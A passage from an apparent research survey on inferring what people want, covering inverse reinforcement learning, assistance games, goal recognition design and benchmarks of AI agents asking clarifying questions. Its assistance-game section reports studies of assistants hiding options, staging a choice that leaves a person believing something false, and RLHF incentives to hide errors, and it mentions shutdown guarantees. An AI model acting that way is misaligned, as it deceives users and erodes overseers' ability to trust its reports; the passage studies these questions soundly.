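Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine the whole reward function up to a constant if they differ in the right way. In practice, a second environment helps little if it barely differs from the first. If the gate jammed only one time in a hundred, an error of 0.01 in either of the woman's relative values would change the estimate of m by 1. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that an observer can easily check, and proves that it is necessary and sufficient.

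An observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts can learn the agent's rewards quickly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of environments. This result excludes harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, which no environment can remove.

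These results depend on knowing how the person chooses and what she believes. If the woman thinks the gate jams only a quarter of the time, the second equation should be w + 0.75m = 0.2, so the market is worth 3.2 to her. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds will estimate half that value.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

If the observer doesn't know how a person chooses, even unlimited environments are not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning and biases. Suppose the observer already knows the person's entire policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

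p(R) = π

For every possible R, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line: let p ignore the rewards and always return π. The observer can therefore rule out no reward function at all. Beth's walk, for example, fits each of these explanations:

| What Beth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To eat at the café | Sensibly, with a weakness for doughnuts |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of movements |
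| To make exactly the movements she makes | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making those movements | By taking the lowest immediate reward |
| To avoid eating at the café | By reversing her wants and then acting as in the first row |

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces Beth's behaviour contains a program for that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. The second, third and fourth rows need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the simplest possible explanations. The last row adds only two minus signs to the first, so it is almost as simple. Counting a program's running time as well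 as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a long explanation can still be the shortest way to produce very complicated behaviour. If human brains combine wants with a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for Beth's behaviour might do the same.

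Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short, and which of the two was shorter could depend on the programming language. In physics, a law with two minus signs that cancel is harmless because it predicts the same events. But a helper keeps the inferred rewards and replaces the person's planner with a better one. This removes one minus sign and leaves the other, so the helper would work hard to keep Beth away from the café.

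### Assumptions and other evidence

The theorem applies to observers who assume nothing about how people choose. It doesn't apply to the model of Evans and colleagues, because that model considers only people who pursue what they want, though with false beliefs, impatience and slips. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a mistake and so can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may judge it differently on another day.

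Shah and colleagues tested how little an observer has to assume to infer an actor's rewards. They simulated unbiased actors and actors who were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with a second version that also made random errors. Assuming that an actor plans the same way on similar tasks is not enough, because the reversed explanation also fits, so they tried two methods that add to this assumption. One first used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the actor plans, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other assumed that the actor plans nearly optimally and adjusted from there.

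On average, acting on the rewards inferred by these methods earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the available reward. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice with the same kind of network gave 79.7%, and assuming optimal choice gave 67.0%. Without the near-optimal start, the second method gave 2.6%, as in the earlier table.

Learning the biases therefore helped, but the network performed much worse than exact planning. The exact calculation assumed no particular bias, yet it earned between 96% and 99% for the naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident actors when they made no random errors. Their systematic errors did little damage, probably because these actors usually still reached the best square, which showed the observer where it was. The exact calculation earned only 9% for the unbiased actor with random errors. None of the actors were people, and real people may not plan in the same way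 from one task to the next.

A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference only if the observer knows they are an optimist.

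Evidence can also come from how an agent reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her rewards would be exactly opposite in the two cases, but her action is the same. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether she had estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's confidence. For a human Alice, an observer would have to know which brain activity represents the cards, and that requires assumptions too.

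Steinhardt and Evans mention evidence that is easier to get. People's choices may be closer to their real values when they take their time, consult experts or try the options first. An observer could give such choices more weight, although that again assumes something about when people choose well. Different kinds of evidence can also be combined. In the framework of Lazzati and Metelli, each piece of feedback is compatible with a set of rewards, and the observer keeps only the rewards that belong to every set. If the observer misreads one piece, it may rule out the true reward.

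### Why mistakes are the central problem

Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a deliberately easy version of the task. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

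Christiano's essay explains why better prediction would not solve this problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI system imitate that person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of those mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to work out which behaviour to keep and which to correct.

Training an AI to predict behaviour accurately can't give it a model of human error, because an accurate prediction of what someone does doesn't show whether it was a mistake. Biology doesn't provide that model either, since the human brain is probably optimised for reproduction, which most people don't want a helper to pursue for them. In a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, people choose rationally enough for a simple model of errors to work. Christiano doubts that such a model would be enough for designing a city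 or running a company.

### The cost of more hidden variables

A model that allows for more kinds of human mistake is more likely to include the true explanation of a person's behaviour, but it takes longer to compute. Evans and colleagues divide each unknown quantity into a limited number of values and check every combination. With ten values each, five quantities give 100,000 combinations and six give a million. For each combination, the program must work out how a person who fitted it would act. If each took a hundredth of a second, five quantities would need about 17 minutes, six nearly three hours and seven more than a day.

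Some additions also make each calculation harder. A person with uncertain beliefs has to plan for what they might find out, and a sophisticated planner has to predict their own later choices. Evans and colleagues reuse intermediate results to save time, but their examples are still small grids with a few restaurants.

Newer methods avoid checking every combination. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses nested particle filters to follow a simulated user's changing beliefs while estimating how quickly the user forgets. It recovered the rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps of a navigation task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to language models playing repeated games. It estimates a model's preferences along with how much the model discounts the future, how precisely it chooses, how often it repeats itself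 or plans only one step ahead, and how often it lapses.

Researchers can also make the problem easier by assuming that they know one of the unknowns. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes simulated people's rewards as given and infers three biases in what they pay attention to. It recovered these biases reliably in tests with 215 different combinations of bias strengths, but leaves inferring rewards and biases together to later work.

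## Learning the intention by asking and acting

An observer that only watches Beth has to wait for the doughnut shop to close before it can tell whether she is avoiding the shop or likes the walk. An assistant could ask her, look more closely at the right moment, or change something and see how she responds. These actions can provide evidence that watching alone may never supply, but they take somebody's time, so the agent has to judge whether the evidence is worth it.

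### Looking or working

Most goal recognition methods assume that observing takes no time or effort and that the observer has nothing else to do. But a household robot may have a bathroom to clean while it works out which door to open for someone. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) treats the robot's chores and its guesses as a single planning problem, a POMDP whose state combines the robot's situation with the person's situation and goal. At each step the robot can do its own work, look at the person or act on a guess.

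In one test, a simulated person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits there for the robot to open it. The robot gets 10 points for each step of work and loses 2 for each look. It gets 100 for opening the right door once the person is there and loses 100 for any other attempt. A look takes up a step in which the robot could have worked, so each look leaves the robot 12 points worse off than working would.

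The best policy is for the robot to work for the first few steps, when a look would reveal little, and then check. If the person left the middle six steps ago and is only four doors away, they must have stopped, so one well-timed look can reveal their intention. If the person is still walking, the robot goes back to work and looks again later. In a second test, the robot shares a room with the person and has to walk over to see what they are doing. The table gives the average returns.

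| | Corridor | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sees the person at all times for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Robot balances looking and working | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Robot only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Robot only helps the person | 68.1 | 53.3 |

A few well-timed observations were nearly as useful as constant observation. But the simulated person always headed straight for the next destination, and the planning program could not handle problems with more than about 6,000 states.

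In *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning*, Saborío and Hertzberg (2024) get around the size limit by planning only the next action from the current belief. In their larger task, which has over 10¹¹ states, a worker assembles toy trucks while a robot restocks the parts and brings glue. Their planner had an average return of −6.0, compared with −11.5 for a standard one, but this comparison doesn't show how much recognising the worker's intention contributed. In one run they examined closely, the robot never refilled the empty container of yellow cabins, which neither truck needed. They also point out that two products may share all their parts but one. A robot that is away when the worker picks up that part can't tell which product the worker is making, and may have to inspect the product directly.

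### Changing the surroundings so that goals show earlier

Goal recognition design, which Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced, changes the environment in advance to make people's goals easier to recognize. Its usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps somebody can take without revealing their goal.

Suppose the kitchen in a house is six steps away through either the hall or the dining room, and the study is six steps away through the hall. People who take the hall to either room share the first five steps, so in the worst case an observer watches five steps without knowing the goal. If the owner locks the door between the hall and the kitchen, everyone bound for the kitchen goes through the dining room, and the observer can tell the goal from the first step. Nobody has to walk further. But if a single motion sensor covers both the hall and the dining room,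 the observer still can't tell the routes apart, so the house needs a separate sensor in each.

Wayllace, Keren and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, extend the measure to cases like this, and to actions with uncertain results. For a course of events τ, let D(τ) be the cost of the longest opening stretch that, as far as the observer can see, still fits more than one goal. The measure is then

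max over π of Σ P(τ | π) × D(τ)

where π ranges over the policies that are optimal for some goal. If a policy hides the goal for four steps 80% of the time and for nine steps when a door sticks, it counts as five.

They tested two kinds of change, removing actions and improving sensors, on 40 problems that included navigation and attacks on computer networks. A single change lowered the measure in 83% of the problems, and two changes did so in 97% of those the program finished. Improving sensors helped in 79% of cases, and removing actions helped in 57%. The largest reductions were from 79 to 38 with improved sensors and from 79 to 48 with removed actions.

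The calculation assumes that people act optimally, so someone who wanders could hide a goal for longer than the calculated worst case. Wayllace and colleagues had security in mind, where the people being observed have no say in the design. In a home, locked doors would inconvenience the occupants and finer sensors would mean closer surveillance, so they may reasonably prefer a helper that takes a little longer to infer their goals.

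### A game in which both players want the same thing

A person who knows that an assistant is trying to help may act differently in order to be understood. An assistance game models this. The person and the assistant share one reward function,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)

where aᴴ is the person's action, aᴬ is the assistant's, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant does well only if the person does, so the assistant has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

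*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption, made in earlier analyses, that both players see the whole state of the world. Each player receives a separate signal, with joint probability O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), and may know things the other doesn't. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair gives a higher expected return.

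RLHF can give an assistant a reason to hide errors, but sharing the person's goals can remove that reason. Suppose an assistant installs a program that works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log showing whether the program works, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, the person runs it only if the program works, for an average of 0.5. An assistant that shares the person's goals therefore does best by turning the log on.

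### Why a well-meaning assistant might show less

Even so, an assistant with the right goals may sometimes give a person less information than it could. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effects and immediate reward but gives the person a strictly more informative signal. "More informative" means somebody could produce the poorer signal from the richer one without knowing the state of the world.

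The assistant may interfere to signal what it knows. Suppose a person wants to install one of four available versions of a program, only one of which works with their other software. The assistant knows which one works but can only remove versions from the list. If it shows all four, the person picks the right one a quarter of the time, but if it hides the three that don't work, the person always picks the right one. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can tell the person which version works.

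The example doesn't contradict the classic theorem that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because the shortened list is less informative only to somebody who doesn't know why the assistant shortened it. A person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the list which version works. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

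An assistant may also interfere with a person's choice to learn what she prefers. Suppose she has to pick one of two computers for a job. Whether a computer has a graphics processor matters 10 points to her, and the brand of its ordinary processor matters 1. Neither computer has a graphics processor, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it has a graphics processor, her choice reveals whether she wants one. She may lose 1 point by ending up with the wrong brand. But when the assistant later chooses for her between computers with and without a graphics processor, it gets the type right every time instead of half the time, which gains her 5 points on average.

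This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. In theory, it also disappears if she plays optimally, because she could use her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors". But that is implausible unless they agreed on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. However, someone who simply believes what the screen shows now believes something false, and many people would object to that even for 5 points.

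Finally, an assistant may leave out details to spare the person an error-prone decision. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better, so that it is worth 4 on average. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the expected results are

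- summary: 4 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴) = 3.93
- manual: 0.5 × 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) + 0.5 × 7 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁷) = 3.86

The manual does slightly worse because a person who learns that little is at stake chooses less carefully. The difference disappears if the person always picks the better setting, since both documents then lead to 4. The theorem behind the example holds for every finite level of reliability, but it shows only that some such game exists. In this example, the gain is under 2% and depends on the Boltzmann rule being the right model of human error.

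Being able to talk therefore removes the need to signal by shortening a list or staging a choice. Emmons and colleagues warn that their theorems assume messages are perfectly clear and take no effort to send or read. Real messages take time to read, and people and machines misunderstand each other.

They also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw the first number for every product, and the assistant saw the second for some of them. The assistant could hide products but couldn't send messages. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. An assistant that saw none of the second numbers did best by hiding nothing, and one that saw more of them had more reason to hide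 products.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the assistant sees the second number for all five products and the person always picks the best visible one. If the assistant hides nothing, the chosen product is worth 1.33 on average. If it hides the two products with the lowest second numbers, the average is 1.42. If it hides four, the average falls back to 1.33 because the assistant decides alone. The experiment involved no real people, who might notice that products were missing and resent their being hidden.

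Partial observation also affects whether an assistant will let people switch it off. Emmons's doctoral thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, revisits earlier guarantees that an assistant will allow this, and finds that they face a new difficulty when neither the person nor the assistant sees everything.

### Planning with an uncertain guess

Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. If the two players share everything they know, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is still hard but probably easier to solve. Communication therefore helps with the computation as well.

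Another way to simplify the problem is to fix a model of the person in advance and compute only the assistant's policy. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, do this for a maze with nine tasks that a person and an assistant have to complete between them. Each task is worth 100 and each step costs 2. The assistant sees where the person goes and updates the probability of each task j by

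new p(j) ∝ p(j) × Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s, j)

where s and s′ are the person's positions before and after the step. When the person finishes a task, the assistant simulates which one they would sensibly do next and mixes that prediction with a random choice. It then plans using the whole set of probabilities, the positions and the list of finished tasks. A neural network learns the policy beforehand by practising on simulated people.

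The new method earned 775.2 on average. An assistant that took the most probable action given its beliefs earned 768.5, one that weighted its plans by the probability of each task earned 764.5, and one that treated its best guess as certain earned 763.1. The new method also came first when movements were less reliable, but its lead was always small.

The person's intention mattered little in this maze. In another comparison, the new method scored 776.1 when it was given the person's true intention and 773.4 when it was given no information about it, a difference barely more than the penalty for one step. These results therefore support the planning method more than the inference. The modelled person also plans as if alone, so the experiment leaves out the teaching and signalling that make assistance games interesting.

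### Instructions in the light of behaviour

People often give instructions while they are in the middle of something, and what they have just done helps to explain what they mean. In an example from Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, a woman has been putting books into a box and asks a robot to pass "that" from the sofa. She probably means a book. If u is the instruction, then

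P(g | actions, u) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) × P(u | g, actions)

The last factor lets the robot learn from the wording. Suppose a book and the room's only coat are on the sofa, other books lie elsewhere, and the woman's actions fit either request equally well. Someone who wanted the coat could ask for it without mentioning the sofa. If 60% of people who wanted this book would mention the sofa, but only 10% of those who wanted the coat would, the probability that she means the book is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86.

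Wan and colleagues train a small neural network, with about five million parameters, instead of computing these probabilities explicitly. The network first predicts the task the woman has in mind for the robot, then chooses the robot's actions. Another version first predicts the part of her own plan that she wants help with, such as getting all the books into the box. They tested both versions on HandMeThat, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, and allowed the robot one attempt. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

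| | Clear instruction | Past actions settle it | Wording also matters | Ambiguity remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Network that goes straight to actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Network that infers the task first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Network that infers her plan, then the task | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with hints and told to infer the task | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |

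Inferring the task first helped at every level of ambiguity, although the network also received correct tasks as extra training data. Inferring the plan as well helped only with the most ambiguous instructions and hurt performance when the instruction was clear.

The networks' lead over people on the harder levels calls for caution, because the instructions came from a simulated speaker and the networks had trained on thousands of examples of its habits. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, didn't have that training. It once fetched a radish for somebody making soup, which is reasonable in a kitchen but was not among the simulated person's possible goals. A real robot could ask which object the woman means if her instruction is still ambiguous after everything it has seen and heard.

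### How well language-model agents ask

Several evaluations have tested whether AI agents built on language models do this. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from well-specified ones. An agent could question a simulated user, another language model that had the original instructions. The table shows how often each of three agents asked any questions, and how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that involved using various software tools and for code repair tasks.

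| | Tools: asked | Tools: success without and with questions | Code: asked | Code: success without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

With complete instructions, these agents had succeeded on 87% to 100% of the tool tasks, so answers to their questions recovered much of the loss but not all of it. The size of the loss is a poor guide to everyday requests, because Pu and colleagues deliberately chose many tasks that agents could not do without the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) likewise found that interaction improved results on coding tasks with incomplete instructions by up to 74%.

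How often a model asks also depends on how the test is set up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions in a simulated company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues recorded 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on tasks from the same simulated company. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask in the first study, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. By then, an agent may have based a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

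The questions also varied in quality. Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge them, and it rated some as unnecessary in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more questions when it was told that the user was less busy. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and the answers raised its average progress by 16.7 percentage points. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The average gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the additional 142.

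Agents may fail to ask about what matters most. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with either complete instructions or an unclear goal, context or set of constraints. The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees, for 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked one, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the task with complete instructions. The table gives percentages of runs.

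| | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Vague constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

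An agent that hasn't been told the goal notices that it is stuck, but one that hasn't been told the constraints can finish the job, so nothing prompts it to ask, and it breaks rules the user never mentioned. It may be harsh to count this as the agent's failure, but users do leave rules unspoken, and they care when an agent breaks them. Answers would also help more when the goal is missing than when it is vague. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when phrases such as "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file the user meant.

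How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked questions in 27% of the incomplete runs with one harness, and in 9% to 11% with the other three. The estimated gains are probably too high, because they were calculated as if any question, however poor, would have brought back all the missing information.

Researchers are training models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask vague questions. Their training rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the probability doesn't change, the question gets 0. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware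 Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also argues that without a reward for reducing uncertainty, models default to safe, generic questions.

The agent must also ask questions that the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to consider this along with relevance. On incomplete software tasks, the model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

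### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a woman tells an assistant to clear out her old reports. The assistant is 90% sure that she wants them deleted and otherwise thinks she wants them in an archive. Doing what she wants is worth 10. Deleting reports she wanted to keep costs 100, while archiving reports she wanted deleted is still worth 8, because they are at least out of the way. On average,

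- deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- archiving is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2
- asking first is worth 10 minus the cost of the interruption

If the penalty for interrupting her is 1, the assistant should ask. If she is in a meeting and the penalty is 3, the assistant should archive the reports without asking. If it couldn't archive them, the only alternatives to asking would be deleting the reports or leaving them alone for a value of 0, and asking would be worthwhile at any penalty up to 10. A safe, reversible action can therefore replace a question, even when the assistant's best guess about what she wants favors a different action.

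A question is also more useful if the answer applies again. If the assistant will face the same choice for five folders, it can ask once how she wants old reports handled. An interruption with a penalty of 3 then averages 0.6 per folder, which makes asking better than archiving even during the meeting.

The probabilities in this calculation come from the assistant's own model. An assistant that is wrongly 99.9% sure that she wants the reports deleted calculates a value of 9.9 for deletion and won't ask, even if an interruption subtracts only 1 from the value of asking. The agents that broke unspoken rules had the same problem, since they had no reason to doubt that they were free to act.

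### What answers leave open

The calculation also assumes that the woman knows what she wants and answers accordingly, but she may be mistaken. If she has forgotten that an auditor needs the reports, she will sincerely tell the assistant to delete them, and repeating the question won't help. The assistant would do better to mention the auditor. *When and What to Ask* (2026) warns that a model that accepts a user's false statement uncritically may amplify the misunderstanding, and tests for this separately from missing information. People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour, like the naive woman at the gym.

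Some people have not decided what they want when an assistant asks them. Suppose 100 people ask for a report for a meeting. Sixty want one page, and the other forty have not thought about the length and will accept whichever option they hear first. If the assistant asks "Ten pages or one?", those forty will choose ten, although none of them intended that beforehand. Asking a thousand more people the same way would give the same misleading 40%. Reversing the order of the options for half of them would show that many are undecided, but not which ones.

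Asking an undecided person what they want may help create the intention the question was meant to uncover. That is often useful, since people have to decide at some point, but it also gives the assistant influence over what they come to want. An assistant could reduce that influence by showing both a short draft and a long one, so that people can react to something concrete, or by making the first version easy to change.

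Evaluations of language-model agents mostly leave these cases out. Pu and colleagues tested agents with a simulated user that had complete instructions and never changed its mind, and Huang and colleagues' estimates assume that one complete specification exists. These evaluations measure how well an agent recovers an intention that somebody has already formed and can state, which a person who is still working out what to do may not have.
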